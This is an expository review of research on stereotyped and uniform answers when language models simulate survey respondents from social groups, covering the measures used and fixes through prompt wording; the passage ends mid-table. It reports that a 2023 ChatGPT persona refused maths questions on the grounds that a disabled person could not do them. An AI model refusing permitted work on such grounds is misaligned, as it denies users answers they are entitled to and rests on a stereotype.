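# Reducing stereotyped simulation of social groups by language models: prompting, sampling, fine-tuning and calibration

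## How persona prompts produce stereotyped and uniform answers

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions as another person. A researcher writes "You are a Hispanic woman", adds a survey question about immigration or health care, and records the reply as a respondent's answer. Social scientists use these replies to test questionnaires before paying for a real survey, and companies use them to test products. Some researchers have argued that they could replace human participants entirely. The replies are cheap and quick to collect, but they tend to sound like a stereotype of the group, and a hundred of them can be so similar that they seem to come from one person.

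Researchers have tried to reduce stereotyped and uniform answers by rewording the prompt, replacing one persona with many, changing how the model picks its words, training the model further on survey answers, or correcting the results afterwards. Any of these can make simulated answers look better without making them more accurate. Extra randomness makes answers more varied whether or not real people vary in that way, and a model that ignores the persona will produce neither stereotypes nor real group differences. The test of each method is therefore whether it brings simulated answers closer to those of real people.

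### From a label to a simulated group

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A *persona prompt* is text that specifies whose point of view the model should answer from. It works by changing these probabilities. For example, "You are a retired farmer" makes some words more likely to follow and others less likely.

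In an invented example, a model without a persona gives "yes" a 70% probability as the answer to a question about stricter gun laws. Adding "You are a Hispanic woman" to the start of the prompt raises the probability to 90%. A researcher who simulates the group by drawing 100 answers will then get about 90 yeses. If 65% of Hispanic women say yes in a real survey, the persona has moved the model's answers further from those of the group it names, and the simulated women agree with one another far more than the real ones do.

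*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure emulation and distinguishes it from estimation, where the researcher asks the model what share of a group would choose each answer. A model can be good at one and poor at the other.

How a model behaves in either role depends on its training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text, from an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. It continues whatever text it receives, so to get an opinion from it, a researcher has to present the question as, say, an interview transcript that stops where the answer should start. *Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of instructions and good replies, and then usually on judgments about which of two replies people prefer. The models that the public uses have all been post-trained, and the leading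 companies do not release the base versions. *Fine-tuning* is any further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, which here mostly means real survey answers.

### Caricature, flattening and misportrayal

These simulations have at least three distinct faults. They often occur together, but fixing one may not help with another.

*Caricature* is the exaggeration of a persona's typical traits at the expense of answering the question. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write forum comments on computers and electronics. The comments stayed on topic when the prompt named only "a person", but turned to identity and LGBTQ+ activism when it named a nonbinary person. Real groups do disagree on some subjects, so a difference between the two sets counts as caricature only when the persona's distinguishing traits displace an answer to the topic. In the forum comments, caricature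 scores were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and broad, harmless topics such as health produced more caricature than narrow or controversial ones.

*Flattening* means that simulated members of a group differ from one another less than real members do. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked models and people what it is like to be non-binary in America. The models often gave the same account of how hard it is when others ignore one's pronouns. The human answers varied more. One person wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

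*Misportrayal* occurs when a model's answers resemble what outsiders say about a group rather than what its members say. In the best-known example, from the same study, GPT-4 was asked about immigration policy while playing a person with impaired vision. It replied that it might see the matter differently because it could not fully see images of crowds at the border, and added, "My perspectives are rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". This is what a sighted person might imagine a blind person would say. The answer is also a caricature, but misportrayal need not involve exaggeration, and detecting it requires asking both members and outsiders.

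Caricature makes groups too different from each other, while flattening makes the people within a group too similar. Attempts to fix these problems can also make groups too similar to each other. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) simulated survey respondents from several countries with four open-weight models (models that anyone can download). When the prompt gave only a country, the differences between countries were 184% to 501% of the human differences. When it gave a detailed personal profile, they fell to between 14% and 59%, even though the detailed profiles usually matched each country's own answers best on the standard measures. Part of that drop may come from the study's design, because the profiles' attributes were drawn from the same fixed list for every country. Still, a researcher who looked only at the standard measures would have chosen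 the method that removed most of the difference between Kenya and Germany.

Simulated answers can resemble real people's in more than one way, and researchers often call all of these *fidelity*. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide fidelity into agreement in the distribution of answers, in how answers relate to people's traits, and in each person's answers. They cite a 2024 audit of ChatGPT in which the direction of an effect was reversed in roughly a third of cases.

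### Members, outsiders and four models of 2023

Wang and colleagues tested the claim about outsiders directly. They chose 16 identities based on race, gender, race combined with gender, age, and disability. For each identity, they used the online platform Prolific to recruit 100 people who hold it and 100 who do not, for a total of 3,200 participants. Members answered as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. For example, a White participant might write as a Black person. In July and August 2023, the researchers had four models, all now long out of date, produce 100 answers each to the same questions under the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America". The models were Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

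Most earlier work used multiple-choice questions, but Wang and colleagues asked for free text. They used three kinds of question where identity might matter: what life is like for someone of that identity, political topics such as immigration or gun regulation, and judgments about a text, such as whether a message is toxic. They deleted phrases like "as a woman" so that these could not produce the result. Then they measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. One measure converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the nearest human answer in each set. Six such measures and four models give 24 comparisons per question.

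On the question about life in America, the White persona was significantly closer to outsiders than to real members of the group in 23 of 24 comparisons, the persona with impaired vision in 18 and the non-binary persona in 16. The political questions came in pairs, which gave 48 comparisons for each identity. The non-binary persona was closer to outsiders in 32 of these, the personas with impaired vision and from Generation Z in 27 each, the woman in 26 and the White persona in only 15. The researchers found no misportrayal in the judgments about texts, since the persona hardly changed the answers and real members and outsiders hardly differed.

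The six measures all describe the same answers, so 18 out of 24 is much weaker evidence than 18 independent findings. For many identities, the human members and outsiders did not differ significantly from each other, so being "closer to outsiders" may mean very little. A few participants also seem to have had a chatbot write their answers (up to 8 in 100 in the eight sets that one researcher checked by hand). The result is most convincing for the non-binary persona and the persona with impaired vision, because it holds across both kinds of question.

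The evidence for flattening is much more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question and nearly every measure of variety. When the free text was sorted onto a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points. The researchers also tried names in place of labels, a higher temperature (a setting that makes the choice of words more random) and personas without any demographic label. Using names and raising the temperature reduced the faults but did not remove them.

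### What audits of newer models find

Flattening persists in models released after 2023. A common measure is the *dispersion ratio*, the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers, so 1 means equal spread. On questions from the World Values Survey, *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports ratios of 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.69 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.60 for Claude Opus 4. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of "digital twins", simulated copies of particular people, in which the twins varied less than the humans on 154 of 164 outcomes.

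Models also still caricature groups, though this depends on the model and the question. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. The post-trained models made the differences between groups about twice as large as they are among real Americans. Their replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, measured by overlap in word pairs. The simulated groups therefore differed too much from each other and had too little variety within them. However, none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and four of the six groups were political or ideological, which may be easier to exaggerate.

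Larger commercial models show a similar pattern on party politics. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave Republican and Democratic personas briefing material, then asked them about their own party and the other one. GPT-5.1's answers followed a stereotype of hostility towards the other party. Gemini's answers about the other party came close to the human ones, but its answers about the persona's own party followed a stereotype of favouritism.

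By contrast, some studies find that persona details barely change a model's answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and that race had the weakest effect. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models 1,144 detailed personas and found that political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers to moral questions. Yet on a personality test, the models that followed their instructions most closely put personas with a "high" and a "low" level of a trait more than six standard deviations apart. Psychologists already consider a gap of two standard deviations huge. Depending on the question, the same persona text can apparently have almost no effect or far too large a one.

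The newer evidence on misportrayal is thinner and less direct. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text is, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt, and compared the ratings with those of real annotators from each group. Adding the profile moved the models' ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. In one example, four women rated a crude comment about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Once the profile said "woman", Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all".

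Occhipinti and colleagues used 7,210 texts to test whether the group label helps at all, and found that for minority groups it often made results worse. This is in some tension with Wang and colleagues' finding that rating tasks are fairly safe, but that study used only a handful of texts and asked a different question, whether models resemble outsiders. The groups that fare badly have also changed little since 2023. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas described themselves in less varied ways and with more *marked words*, which are words significantly more common in text for one group than in text for a reference group.

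### Three likely causes and the repairs they call for

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to the training text. Writers rarely state their own race or disability when they write about immigration, so the text seldom links an opinion to its author's identity. Where a phrase such as "a blind person" does appear, somebody else may well have written it. This would explain the odd result for the White persona, since White Americans seldom mention being White, while other people do mention it. The explanation is a guess based on the pattern of results, as the researchers did not inspect the training text. If it is right, more randomness will not help. The fix has to reflect how group members themselves speak, either through prompts that suggest a speaker instead of naming a category or through fine-tuning on what members have said.

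Post-training is a better-documented cause of flattening. Ziaei followed the 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B through its later training and found a dispersion ratio of 1.22 for the base model, before any post-training, and 0.59 after the first round of instruction training. The base model's answers were, if anything, too varied. Consistent with this, *SimBench* (2025) found that base models tend to be more accurate on questions where people disagree, and instruction-tuned models on questions where they agree. Wang and colleagues instead attributed flattening to cross-entropy, the objective used to train base models, which they argued favors the likeliest text and so suppresses rarer answers. That seems doubtful, because a model scores best on this objective when its probabilities match the real frequencies. If 30% of writers disagree with something, the ideal model gives disagreement a probability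 of 30%.

It is less clear why post-training does this. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that it merges the base model's many voices into a single helpful assistant, which then plays every persona, whether a Hispanic woman or a farmer. They have not tested this, and they acknowledge that post-training may simply make all outputs less varied. Under either explanation, the natural fixes are to use a base model, change how answers are obtained from a post-trained model, or train that model again to match the real distribution of answers. Using a base model is only a partial fix, because the base models in Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests still shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their size among humans.

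The last cause is that the prompt contains too little information. People differ much more within demographic groups than between them, so "a Hispanic woman" leaves out most of what determines a real woman's answer, and the model has to fill the gap with whatever it associates with the label. One remedy is to replace the single group persona with many detailed individual ones, but the model may not use all the detail. Xiao and colleagues gave each persona 26 attributes, and the models kept the most stereotypical ones and dropped the rest. Where a longer description fails, researchers can still collect answers from a small sample of real people and use them to correct the simulated totals. They can do this without knowing what went wrong inside the model, but it corrects only the estimate for the group, not the individual simulated answers.

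## Measuring caricature, and telling real variety from noise

A researcher whose new persona prompt produces less stereotyped answers needs to measure the improvement. Several measures of stereotyping and variety exist, but a simulation can score better on nearly all of them without representing real people any more accurately.

### How CoMPosT scores caricature

Cheng and colleagues designed their method, CoMPosT, for free text, for which surveys provide no list of answers to compare with. It compares a model's text with other text from the same model, so it needs no human answers.

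Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model caricatures nonbinary people when it writes forum comments as them on how to read guitar music. The model first writes 100 comments as a nonbinary person, then 100 on the same topic as just "a person". This second set, the *default-persona* outputs, shows how the model handles the topic when the prompt names no particular speaker. For a third set, the *default-topic* outputs, the model writes 100 comments as a nonbinary person with no topic specified. These show what the model writes for the persona alone.

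The researcher then measures *individuation*, or how easily the persona's comments can be told from anyone else's. A program converts each comment into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier (in this study a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees) learns from 80% of the comments to separate the nonbinary person's remarks on guitar music from the default persona's. Its accuracy on the other 20% is the individuation score. At 0.5 the classifier does no better than chance, so the comments cannot be a caricature, but a high score alone does not show that they are one.

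To find out whether the comments also exaggerate, the researcher looks for words that are significantly more common in the default-topic outputs than in the default-persona outputs, and the reverse. For this example the persona's words might include "identity" and "inclusive", and the topic's words "chord" and "notes". Each word gets an embedding, averaged over the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average of the topic words from the average of the persona words gives the *persona-topic axis*, a direction that runs from talk about guitar music to talk about being nonbinary. The program computes how closely each comment's embedding points along this axis (its cosine similarity), averages the results and rescales them:

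exaggeration score = (S − D) / (P − D)

Here S is the average similarity for the simulation under test, D the average for the default-persona outputs and P the average for the default-topic outputs. A score of 0 means the comments are as close to the topic as those of an unspecified person. A score of 1 means their average similarity is the same as when the model is given no topic. If D were −0.2, P were 0.3 and S were 0.1, the score would be 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

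Cheng and colleagues applied this to GPT-4 in 2023, with 15 personas in two settings, an online forum and an interview. The classifier did better than chance for every persona. In the interviews, its average accuracy was above 95% for all of them, so only the exaggeration score could still separate good simulations from bad ones. One simulated nonbinary guitarist wrote that learning to read music "allows me to express myself in a way that transcends the limits of gender", while the simulated man just recommended the guide. Exaggeration also fell within a single subject as the researchers made health, the worst topic, more specific in five stages, ending with a long question about the best thing someone ever did for their mental health in a dark period. These scores are for a model that is now several generations old, but researchers can run the same procedure on any model.

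The researchers acknowledge one of the method's gaps, which is that a simulation can be full of stereotypes without exaggerating the persona in the way the axis captures. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman and was given no topic, it produced a delighted review of a new vacuum cleaner, but it did not write about housework as any of the other personas. Yet the woman persona had one of the lowest caricature scores.

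A bigger problem is that CoMPosT doesn't compare the model's comments with human answers. Even if real nonbinary guitarists often mentioned gender, it would count such mentions as exaggeration. The score is also an average, so it falls by a quarter if a new prompt makes the model write as "a person" in a quarter of its comments, even if the other three quarters are as stereotyped as before.

### Words, meanings, distance and spread

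Counting marked words is a simpler way to measure stereotyping. A difference in word frequency usually counts as significant if its z-score is above 1.96, and CoMPosT uses the same test to choose the words for its axis. Researchers can see the stereotypes directly in marked words such as "resilient" or "vibrant". But longer texts produce more significant words, and real members of different groups also use different words, so the count is hard to interpret without applying the same test to human text.

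Researchers usually measure variety in free text by computing the average distance between the embeddings of answers from the same simulated group. If 100 answers all make the same point, their embeddings lie close together. Any difference in meaning increases the distance, so off-topic answers and answers that no member of the group would give also raise the average. Only a comparison with human answers can show whether the simulated answers differ in the right ways.

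Answers on a scale allow more exact comparisons. The *Wasserstein distance* measures the least movement along the scale needed to make the distribution of simulated answers match the human one. If 10% of the answers must move two points, the distance is 0.2. When the points are one step apart, the distance equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of cumulative shares (the share answering 1, the share answering 1 or 2, and so on). The distance depends on the length of the scale, so some researchers divide it by the scale's width. It compares only the totals for one question at a time, so it is zero even if a simulation gives the right number of each answer to the wrong people.

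The *dispersion ratio* leaves out even more because it compares only standard deviations. Simulated answers can score a perfect 1 even when they are at the wrong end of the scale. Ziaei notes that a ratio of 0.5 keeps half the standard deviation but only a quarter of the variance, since variance is the standard deviation squared. Averaging the ratio over many questions can also hide large errors, because ratios that are too high offset those that are too low.

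A low spread can be accurate, because some groups really do agree. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compares GPT-4 and several Llama models with the American National Election Studies. In 40% of the demographic subgroups, over 95% of the real respondents gave the same answer about abortion. Small subgroups can look unanimous by chance. The models were still more uniform than the humans.

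For a fair comparison, the human answers also have to come from people who fit the same description as the persona. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), an audit of simulated mental health questionnaires, compares the averages of simulated answers with those of the real population, but not their spread, because each simulation starts from one fixed description. Repeated answers to one description cannot contain the differences between all the people in a population.

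### Splitting the variance

All these measures mix two sources of variety. People with different traits give different answers, and so do people who share the same traits. Statisticians can separate the two because the total variance is always their sum:

total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance within groups

The *explained variance* is the variance of the group averages, the part that known traits such as age or country account for. The *residual variance* is the variance that remains within the groups.

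For example, suppose two groups of equal size answer a five-point question, with averages of 2 and 3 and a variance of 1 within each group. The explained variance is 0.25, the residual variance is 1, and the total is 1.25. A caricature that answers 1 for everyone in one group and 4 for everyone in the other has an explained variance of 2.25 and no residual variance. Its dispersion ratio over the whole population is 1.34, which indicates too much variety even though everyone within each group gives the same answer.

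Real simulations show a milder version of this. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts about one respondent, including 21 statements of personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona, and the researchers compared their answers with the real person's. Because hardly any two people share all 31 facts, the researchers used a regression to estimate how much of the variation in answers those facts explain. The figures below are averages over the 15 questions, with total human variance set to 1.

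| | Explained variance | Residual variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's explained variance is about three times too large, and its residual variance is less than a third of what it should be. These errors largely offset each other, so its total corresponds to a dispersion ratio of about 0.93, only a small shortfall. On some questions, the simulated answers vary more than the human ones. When the question was whether children should learn obedience, the traits alone produced more variation in both models than real respondents showed in total. For GPT-5-mini, a single trait, how much the person values following rules, accounted for two thirds of that variation.

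A good fix therefore has to lower the explained variance and raise the residual variance until both match those of real people. Asking the same persona again adds little residual variance. When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini each question three times, the variation between runs was only 12% of the human residual.

Random answers can add any amount of residual variance, but they never add explained variance. Replacing some of the model's answers with random ones reduces explained variance, because it pulls every group's average towards the middle of the scale. This can look like an improvement when the simulation exaggerates group differences. In the two-group example, replacing two thirds of the answers with random ones shrinks the gap between the groups to the correct size, but it leaves the residual variance at nearly twice the human figure. Researchers therefore need to check both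 explained and residual variance.

One problem with the split is that some of the human residual is noise from mood, misreading and careless ticking. But Suchecki and Florès calculate that such noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the gap between people and GPT-5-mini. They tested only two models and one prompt layout, which always put the personal values just before the question. This may have given the values extra weight.

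Small groups also inflate the explained variance, because the average of a handful of people is partly luck. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests collecting at least 20 to 30 responses in most groups, or using a statistical model that pulls the averages of small groups towards the overall average.

The split also shows why some simulations cannot reach a dispersion ratio of 1. Using 462,000 records from the World Values Survey, Ziaei estimated that the ratio would be only about 0.31 if a simulation gave every persona the exact average answer of the real people who match it. If a model always returns its single best guess for each persona, the low spread comes partly from asking for best guesses.

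### How random answers improve the scores

In an invented example, 50% of a real group answer 1 on a five-point question, 30% answer 2, 10% answer 3, and 5% each answer 4 and 5. A caricature of the group always answers 1. To match the real group, 30% of the caricature's answers would have to move one point, 10% two points, 5% three points and 5% four points, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85.

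Now a researcher replaces about 24% of the caricature's answers with the roll of a five-sided die.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1.11 | 0 |
| Caricature | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.85 |
| Caricature with 24% random answers | 80.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 1.11 | 0.36 |

The standard deviation now equals the human one, so the dispersion ratio has risen from 0 to 1, and the distance has fallen by more than half. But the die contains no information about the group, and 80% of the simulated members still choose 1 while hardly any choose 2. A researcher who tuned the noise to minimize the distance would add too much, because the distance keeps falling until a third of the answers are random. At that point the distance is about 0.28, but the spread is 13% too large.

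Something similar has happened with real data. Ziaei replaced 5% of the answers from a model that had become too uniform with answers from a much less accurate model. The dispersion ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, even though the second model's own distance was 1.00. The weaker model may have supplied some views that the stronger one had lost, but replacing the same 5% with random answers might have worked just as well, and we can't tell which from these two scores.

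### Controls for a claim of real variety

The most direct control is a *matched-noise baseline*. The researcher replaces answers in the original simulation at random until its spread equals that of the repaired version. The repair has to beat this baseline. In the example, a new prompt that reduces the distance from 0.85 to 0.40 does worse than replacing answers with rolls of a die.

A stricter baseline draws a random answer to each question separately, in the proportions that the whole population gives. Suchecki and Florès cite a test by Kumagae and Kaneko that measured how well simulated sets of answers covered those of real respondents. None of the six models beat this baseline.

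Noise also improves the fit to any group, including the wrong one, and researchers can detect this by *swapping the group labels*. Suppose a second real group has the opposite opinions, with 50% answering 5, 30% answering 4, and so on down. The distance between the caricature of the first group and this second group is 3.15. Making 24% of the answers random reduces it to 2.66, an improvement of 0.49, the same as for the first group. A fix that captures something about a group should improve the fit to that group more than to others. The test works only on questions where the real groups disagree, since otherwise even a perfect simulation would fit both equally well.

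The next check is whether traits predict answers as they do among real respondents. Random answers weaken every correlation between traits and answers, so a fix that increases spread while pushing those correlations towards zero is probably adding noise. Answers can also correlate strongly with the wrong trait. When Suchecki and Florès asked how responsible people feel for reducing climate change, the best predictor among real respondents was their country. For GPT-5-mini it was how much the persona cares about nature, the trait worded most like the question. That trait accounted for 62% of the explained variance in the model's answers, compared with 25% among humans.

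Each persona was based on a real person, so the simulated answers could also be correlated with that person's own. The correlation was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary regression on the same traits, fitted to other respondents' answers. Adding independent noise to the answers would only lower these correlations.

Correlations between questions also matter. Someone who is more trusting than their traits predict will probably show it on several questions, while independent random answers lack that consistency. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Phi-3, a small model from 2024, on the World Values Survey. One used persona prompts, and the other had further training on Reddit posts by members of each group. They tested whether groups' scores on different questions were correlated in the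 same way as in the human data. The further training generally gave better answer distributions, so it would have looked like the better method if they had measured only those, but its agreement with the human pattern of correlations was 0.09, against 0.158 for persona prompts.

Williams and colleagues also computed two baselines for these low numbers. When they shuffled each question's human averages among the groups, which keeps the answers but destroys the pattern, agreement fell to about zero. When they randomly split the real respondents in half, the halves agreed at 0.999. The models therefore did slightly better than chance and far worse than a second sample of people would have.

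Splitting the human data this way gives the *human resampling floor* for a distance, or the ceiling for a correlation. In the five-point example, two random samples of 100 people from the same group would differ by about 0.16 on average. A simulation of 100 people can't be expected to get closer than that to a real sample of 100, so a fix that reduces the distance from 0.17 to 0.15 hasn't been shown to help.

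Sampling noise also makes the differences between human groups look larger than they are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) splits each society's respondents in half and finds that about a fifth of the variance between societies in the survey averages is sampling noise. Unless researchers correct for this, a model that reproduced the true differences perfectly would appear to shrink them by about a tenth.

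### When a lower stereotype score means lost differences

A fix can also fail by making every group sound the same. If a new prompt makes the model's answers generic, the classifier in CoMPosT performs no better than chance, the exaggeration score drops to 0 and the marked words disappear. The simulation then has an ideal stereotype score, even though a researcher can learn nothing about the groups from it. Cheng and colleagues write that they want to capture relevant differences, not erase them, but their score cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

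Models can lose all the variation in people's answers, as one of Ziaei's questions shows. The World Values Survey asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Tulu 3 70B, a 2024 model further trained on other questions from the survey, answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries. GPT-4o, also from 2024 but without that training, showed no variation either. The real respondents averaged 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. The models' answers don't look stereotyped, and they were correct for 79% of individuals, because most people answer 1. But a health agency that used them to decide where to campaign against domestic violence would conclude that no country needed a campaign.

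The same model can erase some differences while exaggerating others. Both models in Suchecki and Florès's study gave far too much weight to personal values on most questions. Yet when asked how interested they were in politics, 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's answered "quite interested", compared with 33% of real respondents. One real respondent in five was not at all interested, compared with one simulated respondent in a thousand. On this question, the personas' traits explained less than half as much variation as real people's traits do. Across the 15 questions, GPT-5-mini also made differences between countries too small on average, while making the effect of personal values almost five times too large.

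To catch this, researchers can divide simulated group differences by the human ones, as Chae and colleagues did for countries, and can do this separately for each question and trait. The models overstate the influence of traits fivefold on the obedience question, so averaging over questions before dividing would hide the result for the political interest question.

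## Changing the wording of the persona prompt

Rewording the prompt takes little effort, and it may be the only option for researchers who use commercial models they can't train further. The simplest change is to add an instruction such as "avoid stereotypes". Researchers have also tried rephrasing the survey question, introducing the persona through a name or an interview, and asking about something more specific.

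### Instructions to avoid stereotypes

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested such instructions on the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. The researchers gave the model personas such as "a physically-disabled person" and had it answer questions from 24 tests of knowledge and reasoning, in subjects from mathematics to law. The physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average than the able-bodied one, although the right answers were the same for both. The model often declined to answer on the grounds that a disabled person could not do the calculation. Yet when the researchers asked it directly who is better at mathematics, it replied that disability makes no difference.

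The researchers then added one of three instructions to the persona prompt: not to refuse, to "Make sure that you don't make any stereotypical assumptions about this role", or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human. They tested several phrasings of each on two pairs of personas, with four subjects per pair. Even the best phrasings had little or no effect, and the instruction about competence widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas.

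An instruction like this can change the tone of the answers without changing their content, so a model that no longer mentions the stereotype may still give the wrong answers that go with it. Refusals, which are easy to see and forbid, made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors. But large gaps remained when Gupta and colleagues looked only at questions the model had answered for both personas in a pair. In college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona still scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter persona.

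Adding relevant expertise to the persona did help, for example "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. This is little use in a survey, because disabled historians are not representative of disabled people. The ideal result in this test is also no difference between personas, so an instruction that made them all answer like the model's default would count as a complete success. In an opinion survey, the same instruction would remove the differences that the researcher wants to study.

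More recent work on debiasing prompts is no more encouraging, though it mostly concerns the model's own biases, not simulated respondents. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) concludes that giving a model a persona moves bias around instead of reducing it. It also cites a 2025 study by Himelstein and colleagues, which found that the apparent success of debiasing prompts is often superficial and partly due to flawed measures.

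Another weakness of reminding the model that "people in this group differ" is that the reminder doesn't specify which opinion a given respondent holds. Researchers usually generate each simulated respondent in a separate run from the same text, so at best the reminder spreads the model's probabilities more evenly across opinions. It contains no information about how even they should be or which minority opinions real members hold.

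### Prompts against socially desirable answers

People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, a tendency called social desirability bias. Language models do this too, perhaps because developers train them to avoid offensive statements. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested whether techniques from human surveys could reduce this bias in models. They simulated 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, both from 2024, and GPT-4.1-mini, from April 2025. Each prompt listed eight attributes, including race, age, ideology and party, then asked one of ten questions on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and health insurance.

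They measured the bias with a *desirability gap*, which runs from −1 to 1. For most questions without an ordered scale, the gap is the share of simulated respondents who choose the socially desirable answer minus the share of real respondents who do. For ordered scales, it is the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the width of the scale. With the original wording, the average gap was positive for all three models, so simulated respondents gave more socially desirable answers on average than real ones did.

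One technique added a preamble, like those often used before questions on sensitive topics, that promised nobody would judge the answers and asked for sincerity. Another told the model that it valued "logic, objectivity, and internal consistency". Neither helped consistently, and both made GPT-4.1-mini worse. With the preamble, the average size of its gap, ignoring direction, rose from 0.198 to 0.263. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between its answers and the human ones, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, rose from 0.078 to 0.121. Chapala and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models give more desirable answers when the context suggests an evaluation. Mentioning judgment, even to rule it out, might have the same effect, though this is a guess.

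The researchers also reversed some of the questions, so that agreeing meant the opposite. The results were erratic, partly because a reversed question can become a different one. The original question about gender roles was about a man who works while a woman looks after the home. In the reversed version, the partners shared both the work and the care of the home, and all three models' answers moved much further from the human ones.

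Rephrasing questions in the third person worked better. The prompt asked how "this respondent" would answer instead of "what do you think", and the researchers also replaced loaded words in four of the questions. The average size of the gap fell from 0.314 to 0.249 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.198 to 0.148 for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose from 0.178 to 0.221 for Llama 3.1 70B. The larger Llama model's answers already favored gay marriage less often than real respondents' answers did, and the new wording moved more of them to "oppose", widening the gap on that question from about −0.17 to −0.36. A prompt that discourages desirable answers helps only if the model gives too many of them, which researchers need human answers to determine.

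Only the smaller Llama model's improvement was consistent enough across questions to suggest that it would carry over to new ones. When the only change was a switch to the third person, the gap shrank reliably for both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. That makes the third person the best supported of these changes. But Chapala and colleagues compared the whole simulated population with the whole real sample, so their results don't show whether any particular group came closer to its real members. Also, on all nine questions that had a socially desirable answer, that answer was the more left-leaning one, so some of what they measured may be political slant.

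### Interviews and names

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* examined 47 earlier studies and found three common formats for persona prompts. The direct format is "You are a Hispanic woman", and the third-person format is "Think of a Hispanic woman". In the interview format, the prompt is a transcript in which an interviewee answers questions about gender and race before the interviewer asks the real question. The studies also signaled the group in three ways: an explicit label such as "a Hispanic woman", a structured label such as "a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'", or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". Most used the direct format and explicit labels. Only four used interviews, and only four used names.

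The researchers tested all nine combinations, each in two phrasings, on five open-weight models released between July 2024 and March 2025. They combined five races or ethnicities with three genders to get 15 groups. For every group and prompt, each model wrote 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media bios. It also answered 100 Pew survey questions for the eight groups with human data, which left out nonbinary and Middle Eastern people.

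The table shows the estimated effects of replacing the direct format with the interview format, and explicit labels with names. Variety is the average embedding distance within a group, and survey distance is the Wasserstein distance to the group's real answers. "None" means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Model | Marked words: interview | Marked words: names | Variety: interview | Variety: names | Survey distance: interview | Survey distance: names |
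|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −11.6 | −14.2 | none | +0.068 | none | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.1 | −6.2 | +0.041 | +0.021 | −0.019 | +0.005 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −3.7 | −5.6 | +0.030 | +0.034 | −0.013 | −0.010 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −3.5 | −4.5 | +0.018 | +0.036 | −0.009 | none |
| Gemma 3 27B | −15.3 | −18.9 | none | +0.068 | −0.006 | none |

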